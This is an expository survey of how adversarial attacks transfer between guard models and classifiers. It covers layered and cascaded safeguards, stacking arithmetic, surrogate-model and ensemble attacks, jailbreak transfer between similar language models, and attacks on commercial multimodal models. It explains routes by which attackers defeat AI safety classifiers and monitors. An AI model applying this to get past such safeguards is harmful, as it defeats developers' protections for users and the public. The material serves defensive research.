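# How well adversarial attacks transfer across ensembles of guard models

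## Guard models, layered guards and the case for stacking them

A guard model is a classifier that checks a large language model's prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers add guards because a language model's own training to refuse dangerous requests fails against some attackers. The large developers run several safeguards around one model, expecting one to catch attacks that another misses. Whether this works depends largely on transfer, which is how often an input built to fool one model also fools a different one. Researchers have studied transfer in image classifiers for more than a decade, but in guard models only recently.

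### What a guard reads

A guard can classify either the user's request, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls prompt moderation, or the answer in the context of that request, which it calls response moderation. Prompt moderation saves computation when it blocks a request, because the main model doesn't have to generate an answer. Response moderation happens later but uses better evidence, because the guard has the text that would do the harm.

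*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these safeguards, adds a third place to intervene, while the model is still generating. Developers often put a probe there, which is a small classifier that works on the language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes on the way to each word. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. According to *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), a guard outside the model is easy to update but can use only text, while a probe can detect only behaviour that the model represents in its activations.

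*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of having a classifier read the prompt and answer together. Anthropic, the researchers' employer, had built a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in it over 695,000 queries. When a single classifier judged each answer alongside its prompt, testers found 2 over 226,000 queries, about half as many per query. Two is a small number from which to estimate a rate, but the result fits the researchers' explanation that some harmful answers look innocent to a classifier that can't see the prompt.

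Most public guards are language models of modest size, fine-tuned to output a verdict. Current families include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. They start from different base models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) traces Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma to Gemma 2, WildGuard to a Mistral model and Qwen3Guard to Qwen3. But guards with different names can still share training data or weights. A multilingual guard called PolyGuard was trained partly on machine translations of WildGuard's data, and *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that Aegis-Guard is Llama Guard with further training.

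### Thresholds

Many guards output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also causes more false refusals, in which the system blocks a harmless request. Unless the scores separate harmful from harmless text perfectly, the developer has to accept some missed attacks and some false refusals.

Developers often choose an acceptable rate of false refusals first, because nearly all traffic is harmless, and accept the resulting misses. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in most of their comparisons so that a guard would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They write that an earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38% of live traffic, which limited how widely the company could use it.

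Public guards differ widely on this trade-off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models let through 97–99% of the harmless prompts but caught at most 22% of the harmful ones, while several other guards struck a better balance. Some developers let users choose how strict the guard is. Aegis-Guard comes in "Defensive" and "Permissive" versions, and Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe.

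A developer can also make false refusals less disruptive. Anthropic deliberately gave Claude Fable 5 a broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a narrower one. Many of the requests blocked by the model's safeguards go to another Anthropic model, which may answer them.

### Ways of combining guards

The simplest rule is to block a request if any guard flags it. Another is to block it only if a majority of guards do. Suppose that three guards each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and that their errors are independent, so an error by one guard doesn't change the chance of an error by another. If one flag is enough to block a request, the trio misses 0.1% of attacks and refuses almost 3% of harmless requests. If two flags are needed, it misses 2.8% of attacks and refuses 0.03% of harmless requests. A system can also average the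 guards' scores and apply one threshold to the result, so that one guard's very high or low score can outweigh another's borderline score.

Running every guard on every request takes a lot of compute, so developers often arrange them as a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a better one. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe monitors every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a classifier made from a smaller Claude model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. During a month's trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used roughly a fortieth of the compute needed by the single classifier that read prompt and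 answer together.

The drawback of this saving is that an exchange the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier, so an attack only needs to get past the probe. If a screening guard misses 10% of attacks and the guard behind it misses 10% of what it receives, the cascade misses 19%, which is worse than either guard alone. Developers compensate by setting the screening threshold very low, which they can do because a flag at that stage sends the exchange to the next guard rather than refusing it. A screen that is too lax can miss many attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a design whose opening gate cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent them to the model with no defence. The final version applies its defences to every request.

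Here, layered guards are several safeguards around one model, any one of which can block a request. Large systems combine such layers with cascades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse some requests and, for higher-risk uses, classifiers on its activations that can pause an answer while a separate check runs. The system also has a two-tier monitor, in which a fast topic classifier selects conversations for a slower reasoning model that can block the answer. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account afterwards.

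### Attacks and how to count them

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model misjudge it. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a language model to give an answer it is meant to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but what counts as success differs between experiments. In a test of a guard alone, a harmful input succeeds if the guard lets it through. In a test of a whole system, Wang and colleagues count a success only if the guard allows the exchange and the model also produces harmful content, so an input that gets past the guard still fails if the model refuses.

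An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They can calculate how a small change to the input would move the model's score, and can search for a successful input in private. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and observe the responses, and each failed attempt may draw the developer's attention. The weights of Llama Guard and the other public families are free to download, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep their production guards' weights private. Some people have access between these two levels. For example, outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received live classifier labels and the reasoning of its safety monitor, which ordinary users never get.

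An attacker who can't see a model's weights may still be able to attack it by transfer. They build the attack against a source model they can inspect (some papers call this a surrogate), then try it on a held-out model, which played no part in building it. The transfer rate is the share of inputs successful on the source model that also succeed on the held-out model.

| | Pass guard B (held-out) | Blocked by guard B | Total |
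|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass guard A (source) | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Blocked by guard A | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The attack success rate is 60% on A and 20% on B, where 20 of the 100 inputs pass. Of the 60 inputs that pass A, 18 also pass B, so the transfer rate is 30%. This is higher than the plain success rate on B because it leaves out the 40 inputs that failed on A, only 2 of which pass B. The same attack can look more or less portable depending on which figure a paper reports, so the denominator is worth checking. A developer who runs both guards and lets either one block cares most about the 18 inputs in 100 that pass both.

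### The case for stacking

Developers and researchers recommend layers far more often than they explain why layers should work. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, boil the usual reasoning down to the hope that another detector may catch what one misses. Spelled out, the case has three premises:

1. Each guard stops most attacks.
2. What passes one guard is usually stopped by another.
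3. An attacker cannot readily find an input that passes them all.

Stacking guards is attractive because, if they fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their separate miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this rule for any number of layers. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, and a third of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%. A developer who cannot make one classifier ten times better can apparently get the same improvement by adding another ordinary one.

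All of this assumes that the added guard does as well on the 100 attacks that got past its partner as it does on attacks in general, but those 100 may be the hard ones. If both guards missed exactly the same inputs, the pair would miss 10%, and the added guard would stop nothing new. In the invented table, 18 in 100 inputs pass both guards, compared with the 12 expected if their misses were independent (60% of 20%). The dispute is over how much a second guard helps. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated misses reduce the benefit but don't necessarily eliminate it, since the second guard helps whenever it blocks anything that the other admits.

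Its benefit also has to outweigh the false refusals, which accumulate when any layer can block. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled a stack of seven safeguards and set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of a sample of ordinary instructions. The stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, whereas they would have expected 60% from the members' separate results.

The easiest premise to check is that each guard stops most attacks, and the results vary with the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitor flagged 87.7% of the high-risk biology prompts in a deliberately difficult test set and 89.7% of the high-risk biology answers. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9% and 79.8%. All ten public guards that Young tested did worse on newly written attacks than on published ones, so a good score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that a guard stops most attacks.

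The arithmetic for stacking guards depends mainly on the claim that another guard will usually stop what one lets through, which advocates of stacking have mostly assumed. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, recommend stacking guards because their mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated". They compare the result to the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which every slice has holes but the holes seldom line up. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is sensible, but it does not show that the safeguards' mistakes have become less correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that before their work nobody had measured this correlation for any pair of language-model safeguards.

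Two guards could have independent misses on a fixed set of attacks and still both fail against an attacker who designs an input to pass both. The case for stacking guards therefore depends on such an input taking a lot of time and resources to find. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI makes the related argument that if a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the resources the attacker needs rise steeply. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned.

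Attempts to find universal jailbreaks have had mixed results. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production cascade over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI began fixing the ones it received, and the institute expected further testing to find more like them. The two exercises covered different subjects and measured success differently, so their results can't be used to rank the two companies' defences. The institute's access may also explain part of the gap, since it had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

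## Attacks built against one model and why they work on another

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools another, even when the two were trained on different images. They tested transfer on small pictures of handwritten digits. Larger experiments followed, along with several explanations of why separate models share weaknesses. These explanations matter for guards because a developer can't try every attack in advance and wants to predict from the guards themselves which ones are likely to fail together.

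### Early results on images

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested five kinds of classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each kind, the researchers trained five models, each on its own set of 10,000 images. Inputs built against one logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, fooled the other four logistic regressions more than 94% of the time. Inputs built against one neural network fooled the other neural networks at least 49% of the time. Giving each model its own training images did little to prevent transfer when all the images came from the same collection.

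Attacks also transferred between different kinds of model, though less evenly. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the inputs built against a logistic regression, while the neural network misclassified at most 38% of the inputs built against any of the models. The researchers then combined one model of each kind and took their most common answer. Inputs built against the logistic regression alone fooled this vote up to 44% of the time. The logistic regression had one of the five votes, which helped the attack, but the attack could succeed only if models that work quite differently also made errors.

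Their best-known result comes from attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They uploaded MNIST training images to both services, each of which trained a classifier and kept its workings hidden. They then used 800 queries to each service to collect labels, trained a source model to imitate those labels, and built attacks against the source model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's misclassified 88.94%, though both had labelled about 92% of unaltered test images correctly. The misclassification rates count all the altered images, including any that the source model classified correctly, so they are attack success rates, not transfer rates.

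Hiding a model's weights was not enough to protect it, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Amazon's classifier turned out to be a logistic regression, the kind of model on which transfer worked best. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which is enough to be visible.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They took five public neural networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, and attacked each network in turn. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack only if it gives the label the attacker chose.

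Untargeted attacks on one network fooled each of the others 61–95% of the time. Targeted attacks, which try to make a network give a chosen label, worked every time on the network they were built against but produced that label on another network in only 0–4% of cases. Larger alterations didn't help. Targeted attacks transferred often only when they were built against several networks at once.

A targeted attack that misses its chosen label can still cause a model to mislabel the image. Liu and colleagues sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose models and training data they knew nothing about. Of the targeted images built against a single network, 57% received labels that the researchers judged unrelated to the picture, but only 2% received a label close to the chosen one.

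Only fairly large alterations transferred well, changing pixel values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. Fainter ones fooled the source network but transferred poorly. Random noise was much less effective, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Attacks did not always transfer better between networks with similar architectures. Three of the five networks were versions of ResNet, but attacks built against the larger versions fooled the smallest no more often than attacks built against an unrelated network.

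In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) asked how far such results depend on which source model is used. They trained 102 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels. The classifiers shared an architecture and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. Two served as source models and the other 100 as held-out models. With matching attack settings, the two sources led to the same outcome in 80% of untargeted trials and 82% of targeted ones. Much of that agreement came from inputs that fooled none of the held-out models. Without those inputs, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. Removing shared failures was bound to lower the figures, but the drop is large for two models that a developer would regard as interchangeable.

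They concluded that an attacker who can't risk a single failure, such as a spy, can't rely on transfer. The average untargeted attack fooled 36% of the held-out models on these photographs and 8% in a similar test on digits. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because the method used in these tests moves each input barely across the source model's boundary between labels, where a slight difference between models can undo the attack. Many attackers of guard models can also risk failure, because they can try again with another input unless the developer bans them.

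In their digit results, different alterations of the same image had similar chances of transferring (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), while chances across all the images varied much more (18 points). Some starting images were easy to push over the boundary in many models, but most were not. If harmful requests differ in the same way, two stacked guards will tend to miss the same ones, even when the attacker has aimed at neither guard.

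### Which case a guard resembles

Many guards in effect choose between two labels, harmful and harmless. Any error on a harmful input gives the attacker the label they want, so the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks disappears. The closest precedent in the ImageNet work is therefore the 61–95% figure for untargeted attacks, and the 0–4% figure for targeted attacks gives developers little reason to feel safe.

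In other ways, attacking a guard is harder than attacking an image classifier. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image a little and leave the picture looking much the same. An attacker of a guard must change the words but keep the harmful meaning, so that the guard misclassifies the request while the protected model still understands and answers it. If the two models are alike, a change that confuses the guard may also confuse the protected model. Getting a useful harmful answer is also closer to a targeted attack, since most ways of disturbing a model's output produce nothing the attacker wants.

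Malware detectors resemble guard models more closely than photo classifiers do. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, attacked detectors trained on about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each detector had two labels and a threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps, much as a guard's developer first fixes the rate of false refusals. The researchers let the attack only add features, up to 30, so that each malicious app would keep working. Attacks still transferred between detectors, and broadly the same factors predicted how well they transferred as in the paper's tests on digits.

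A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was easy to fool on digits but much harder to fool on malware. The researchers think this is because the attack on digits changed almost every pixel, so it nearly always disturbed something that each tree relied on, while the attack on an app changed only a few features and rarely reached all the trees. How well a group of models resists transfer therefore depends partly on how much of the input the attacker can change. A jailbreak falls between the two settings because it can replace most of the words in a prompt, but only with words that preserve the request.

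### Shared fragile features

One explanation of transfer starts from the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial inputs exploit patterns that really do help a classifier on ordinary data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

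average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than zero.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each input:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ that is also greater than zero.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but fragile, and the paper calls it "non-robust". Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so the classifier learns fragile features along with robust ones.

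To test whether fragile features are useful by themselves, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they might slightly alter a photograph of a dog so that it still looked like a dog to a person but an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and then store it with the label "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations only exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing about cats.

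On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the new classifier labelled 63.3% of normal photographs correctly when the researchers had picked the false labels at random. It still scored 43.7% in a harder version, where they gave every image of one class the same false label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on the original images scored 95.3%. The small alterations evidently carried real information about the classes.

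This could explain why attacks transfer. Two models that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile features, so an alteration that reverses such a feature misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet. Attacks built against the ResNet more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from those images. The result is only a correlation across a small sample, but it is what the explanation predicts.

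This explanation does not cover every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial images that do not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn the task from them. Some weaknesses therefore seem specific to one model, and a second model is likely to stop attacks that use only those.

How well attacks transfer between guards may depend on how similar their training data are. A text guard might rely on vocabulary or phrasing that is common in the harmful prompts it was trained on but is not what makes them harmful. Another guard trained on the same prompts could easily learn to rely on the same wording. This is a concern for pairs such as PolyGuard and WildGuard, whose training data overlap. But even training guards on different prompts may not prevent transfer. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on sets with no images in common,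 and attacks still transferred easily between them.

### Gradients that point the same way

A second explanation looks at the trained models rather than their data. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is for a given input and label. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the input increases that number fastest, and its length is how fast the number rises. An attacker who has the source model's weights can calculate its gradient and move the input that way. Demontis and colleagues worked out what the same move does to a held-out model:

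added loss on the held-out model ≈ ε × G × cos θ

Here ε is the size of the alteration, G is the length of the held-out model's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the transferred attack adds as much loss as one built with full access to the held-out model. It adds half as much when cos θ is 0.5, and none when the gradients are at right angles and cos θ is 0. The formula is a linear approximation of the loss around the input, so it is most reliable for small alterations.

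The researchers tested this on images of the digits 8 and 9, using models that ranged from logistic regressions to neural networks. Attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned, and a held-out model with a large G was more vulnerable whatever the source. Simpler models, which the researchers had prevented from fitting their training data too closely, made better sources on average, and they worked almost as well with a fifth of the data. A complicated model's loss has many small dips and peaks that other models don't share, and an attack can get stuck on one of them. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for neural networks on CIFAR-10, where attacks transferred best from models trained to be smooth, regardless of how the held-out model had been trained.

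The ImageNet results fit the formula less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular to each other for most images. By the formula, an attack that takes one step along the source network's gradient should hardly affect the others, but such an attack fooled them 75–93% of the time. The step was large, so the straight-slope approximation may have failed. Liu and colleagues also mapped the region around one photograph in which each network gave the correct label. The edges of these regions lined up well across networks, even though the gradients at the photograph did not. Measuring gradients only at the starting input can therefore miss much of the weakness the networks share.

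*TRS* (2021), a paper on image classifiers named after the training method it introduces, puts limits on transfer in mathematical form. It counts a transfer when both models label the original input correctly and the altered input then fools both. This corresponds to the 18 in 100 inputs that pass both guards in the earlier table, rather than to the 30% transfer rate. For a targeted attack, the paper proves a lower bound that simplifies to:

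probability of transfer ≥ C − k√(1 − S)

S is the gradient similarity, the lowest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. C and k are positive numbers that depend on the attack and on each model separately. They combine how often the attack works on the source model, how often each model errs on ordinary inputs, the size of the alteration, and how smooth each model is. Untargeted attacks have a bound of similar form.

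With invented values of C = 0.9 and k = 0.8, the lower bound on the transfer rate is 90% when the gradients are identical (S = 1). The bound drops quickly at first, to 65% at S = 0.9, and then more slowly, to 33% at S = 0.5 and 10% at S = 0. Actual transfer could still be close to 100%, even at S = 0.

Attacks can transfer between two models even when the models' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. Suppose each model's decision boundary is a zigzag line running from west to east across a plane, with inputs to the south labelled "harmful" and inputs to the north labelled "harmless". Wherever the first line runs north-east, the second runs south-east, and vice versa, so neighbouring segments are always at right angles. Each model's gradient is perpendicular to its own boundary, so the two gradients are also at right angles almost everywhere. But the lines are never more than a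 short distance apart, so an attack that moves an input far enough north to cross one has at least nearly crossed the other.

Two models' decision boundaries can meet at right angles and still stay close together only if they have sharp corners. If the boundaries can bend only gradually, they must soon move apart, leaving large regions where an input has crossed one boundary but not the other. An attack that lands in such a region fools one model and fails on the other. The paper uses "smoothness" to mean this gradual bending. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the input moves, so a low β means a smooth model.

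The paper's upper bound, which caps transfer, includes smoothness explicitly:

probability of transfer ≤ (L₁ + L₂) ÷ (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βε²)

L₁ and L₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and m is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label before any alteration. B is the maximum length of either gradient, ε is again the size of the alteration, and S′ is the highest cosine between the gradients, whereas the lower bound used the lowest. The upper bound holds only while the denominator is positive. A large β makes the denominator small or negative, and the formula then gives no useful limit.

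Gradient similarity has a modest effect here. Going from identical gradients (S′ = 1) to gradients at right angles (S′ = 0) reduces the bracketed term that contains it from 2 to about 1.71. Shorter gradients and greater smoothness can matter just as much. An experiment in the paper supports this. Under a strong white-box attack, a group of digit classifiers trained only to have dissimilar gradients got every image wrong, while a group also trained for smoothness got 93% right.

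Demontis and colleagues found that smooth source models produce attacks that transfer better. This is compatible with smoothness also helping the defender, because smoothness makes a model's gradients a better guide to how it behaves further from the input. An attack on one smooth model will therefore very likely work on another with similar gradients, but probably won't work on one whose gradients differ.

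These bounds are hard to apply to guards. They use the most extreme similarity over every possible input, while in practice people measure the average over a test set. They also assume continuous changes of limited size, but text changes in whole words, and an attacker may replace an entire prompt.

### Similar language models share jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open language models using a similarity measure that needs no gradients. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They were chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, not guard models.

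The measure compares how two models group ordinary prompts. The researchers ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded its activations for the last token of each prompt, at a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of neighbour links in both models' lists divided by the number in either. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they share 50 out of 150 links for each prompt, which gives a score of 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare. Because the prompts were harmless, the score doesn't directly measure whether the models refuse the same things.

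They then applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 adversarial prompts ten times on every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. A prompt counted as successful if any of its ten answers scored at least 0.5. Allowing ten attempts makes success more likely than allowing one, but it reflects what a persistent attacker can get.

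For each pair of the 20 models, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicted its success on the other, the held-out model. Their score is the chance that a successful prompt had been stronger on the source than an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 means that strength on the source gives no information and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. They scored each of the 190 pairs in both directions and averaged the results. Pairs of highly similar models never had a weak score. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the score rose fairly steadily with similarity.

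A pair of models could score well even if few jailbreaks worked on the held-out model, as long as those few were the strongest on the source model, so this score is not a transfer rate. The researchers also chose the layer for their similarity measure because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look stronger than it would on new models.

This correlation could have other causes, since similar models often come from the same company and may have had similar safety training. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, both for the fixed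 set of prompts and for new attacks built against the imitator. The training data included none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests, so the imitator could not have learned that model's weaknesses from examples of them.

The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer. It is less conclusive about why, since imitation also changes other things, such as a model's style of answering. The similarity score jumped early in training and then levelled off, and transfer did not follow it closely. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

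Similarity between models does not explain all of the observed transfer. No highly similar pair had a weak transfer score, but some dissimilar pairs had strong ones. One possible reason is that some jailbreak strategies work on almost every model and others on almost none. The strategies would then rank in roughly the same order on any two models, even if the models group harmless prompts very differently. A developer could therefore treat high similarity between two models as a warning, but low similarity would not show that the pair is safe.

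Two models can group prompts in the same way and still differ inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that skip the text and insert optimised numbers directly into a language model. These attacks worked on the model they were built against but mostly failed on others, even though earlier work had shown text jailbreaks transferring between language models. This is consistent with the neighbour measure, which records only which prompts lie close together, not the coordinates each model uses. A text prompt passes through each model's own encoding, so it can exploit a pattern that two models represent with different numbers, whereas inserted numbers fit only the model they came from. Ordinary users of a guarded system can send only text, so they can use only the kind of attack that transfers better.

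Angell and colleagues take their results as a reason to put separate classifiers around a language model. Their results also suggest choosing those classifiers carefully. If fine-tuning leaves most of a base model's groupings in place, a guard such as Llama Guard 3 may share weaknesses with a Llama model it protects, or with another guard built from the same base.

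## Attacks optimised against several models at once

In a joint attack, an attacker who can inspect several models builds a single input to fool them all. An attacker who has the weights of every guard in a stack can target the stack directly. If the guards are private, the attacker can target similar public models instead, hoping that an input that fools many of them will also fool the private ones. The ImageNet experiments of 2016 were early evidence that this can work, since targeted attacks built against one network rarely transferred to others, but those built against several often did.

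### The joint objective

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, are a different group from the one behind the 2016 experiments. They write a targeted attack on image classifiers as a minimisation. The attacker takes a photograph, picks a false label y and looks for an altered image x that will

minimise the average of L(fᵢ(x), y) over the source models i = 1, 2, …, T,

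while changing no pixel value by more than ε.

T is the number of source models, fᵢ(x) is the output of model i, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's target label. The bound ε is usually 8/255 or 16/255, so each colour value in a pixel can change by at most 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the average loss on the correct label.

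The formula does not include the held-out model, which the attack is meant to fool. Liu and colleagues treat this as a problem of generalisation. A joint attack fits an image to the source models in the hope that it will fool a new model, much as a developer fits a classifier to sample photographs in the hope that it will work on new ones. An image fitted to one model can exploit that model's quirks, just as a classifier fitted to a few photographs can memorise them. Adding source models makes the attack depend less on any one model's quirks and more on weaknesses they share.

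The analogy leads to a theorem. If the source models are drawn independently at random from some population of models, the attack's average loss on that population approaches the lowest achievable value as the number of source models, T, grows. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Real models are not independent draws. The classifiers in the main experiment were all trained on ImageNet, so the researchers treat the theorem as a sign that attacks should converge, not as an explanation of their measurements.

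### Gradient conflict

The simplest way to minimise the average loss is to move the image repeatedly along the average of the source models' gradients. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. If each has length 1 and all are at right angles to each other, the average of four has length 0.5 and the average of 64 has length 0.125. Gradients that oppose each other cancel more. The right-angled case is realistic because the gradients of the five networks in the 2016 experiments were nearly at right angles.

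Liu and colleagues call this gradient conflict. They ran a standard attack for ten steps against groups of up to 30 models, and the average gradient shrank towards zero as the group grew, until the attack stopped making progress. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in roughly random directions. Algorithms that reduce the variation between gradients, or favour directions the models' gradients share, avoided the problem. Extra source models still helped plain averaging somewhat, but it did worse than these algorithms and its success rose less steadily.

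Stacking guards whose gradients point in different directions would hinder only an attacker who uses the simplest method. In the *TRS* experiment, dissimilar gradients alone did not stop a strong attack.

### What each extra source model adds

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues collected 64 public classifiers of many designs. They took 100 photographs and five false labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), set ε to 8/255, and built attacks against randomly chosen groups of between 1 and 64 models. They then tried the results on seven held-out classifiers with different architectures. The attack success rate on the held-out models followed a simple rule:

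success rate = α log T + C

C is the success rate with one source model, because log 1 is zero. The slope α depended on the false label and on the held-out model's architecture.

If α and C are both 0.1 (invented values) and the logarithm is to base 2, one source model gives a success rate of 10%, two give 20%, eight give 40% and 64 give 70%. Each doubling adds ten percentage points, but the first requires one extra model and the sixth requires 32. The rule cannot hold beyond 512 models, where these values give a success rate of 100%.

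The rule fitted the data fairly well, with a typical error of 5 or 6 percentage points in the success rate (mean squared error 0.0023–0.0040). Results for small groups varied erratically with the models in them. With the best algorithm, three of the held-out networks gave the attacker's label 58–79% of the time when that label was car or ship. These rates are far higher than those of single-source targeted attacks in 2016, although the images, networks and bounds were different.

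Extra source models also helped against six defended classifiers, even though none of the 64 source models had such defences. Two of the classifiers had been trained on adversarial images, and four cleaned up each image before classifying it. Liu and colleagues report that large groups of source models raised the success rate by more than 20% on the adversarially trained classifiers, by more than 30% on a classifier that used an image generator to remove alterations, and by more than 70% on one with a trained denoiser.

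### Commercial models

Many models that accept images have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, a connector called a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. CLIP is a widely used family of public encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Liu and colleagues took 12 encoders of this kind as source models and altered photographs so that the encoders represented them like a picture of something else. They asked commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to describe the altered photographs.

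| False content | GPT-4o success, ε = 8/255 | GPT-4o success, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |
| Average | 47% | 86% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, which holds for three of the five targets at the larger bound. The scoring was also lenient, because a description counted as a success if it mentioned the target at all. A stricter score that excluded descriptions mentioning noise or poor image quality gave success rates above 30% on most targets at the smaller bound.

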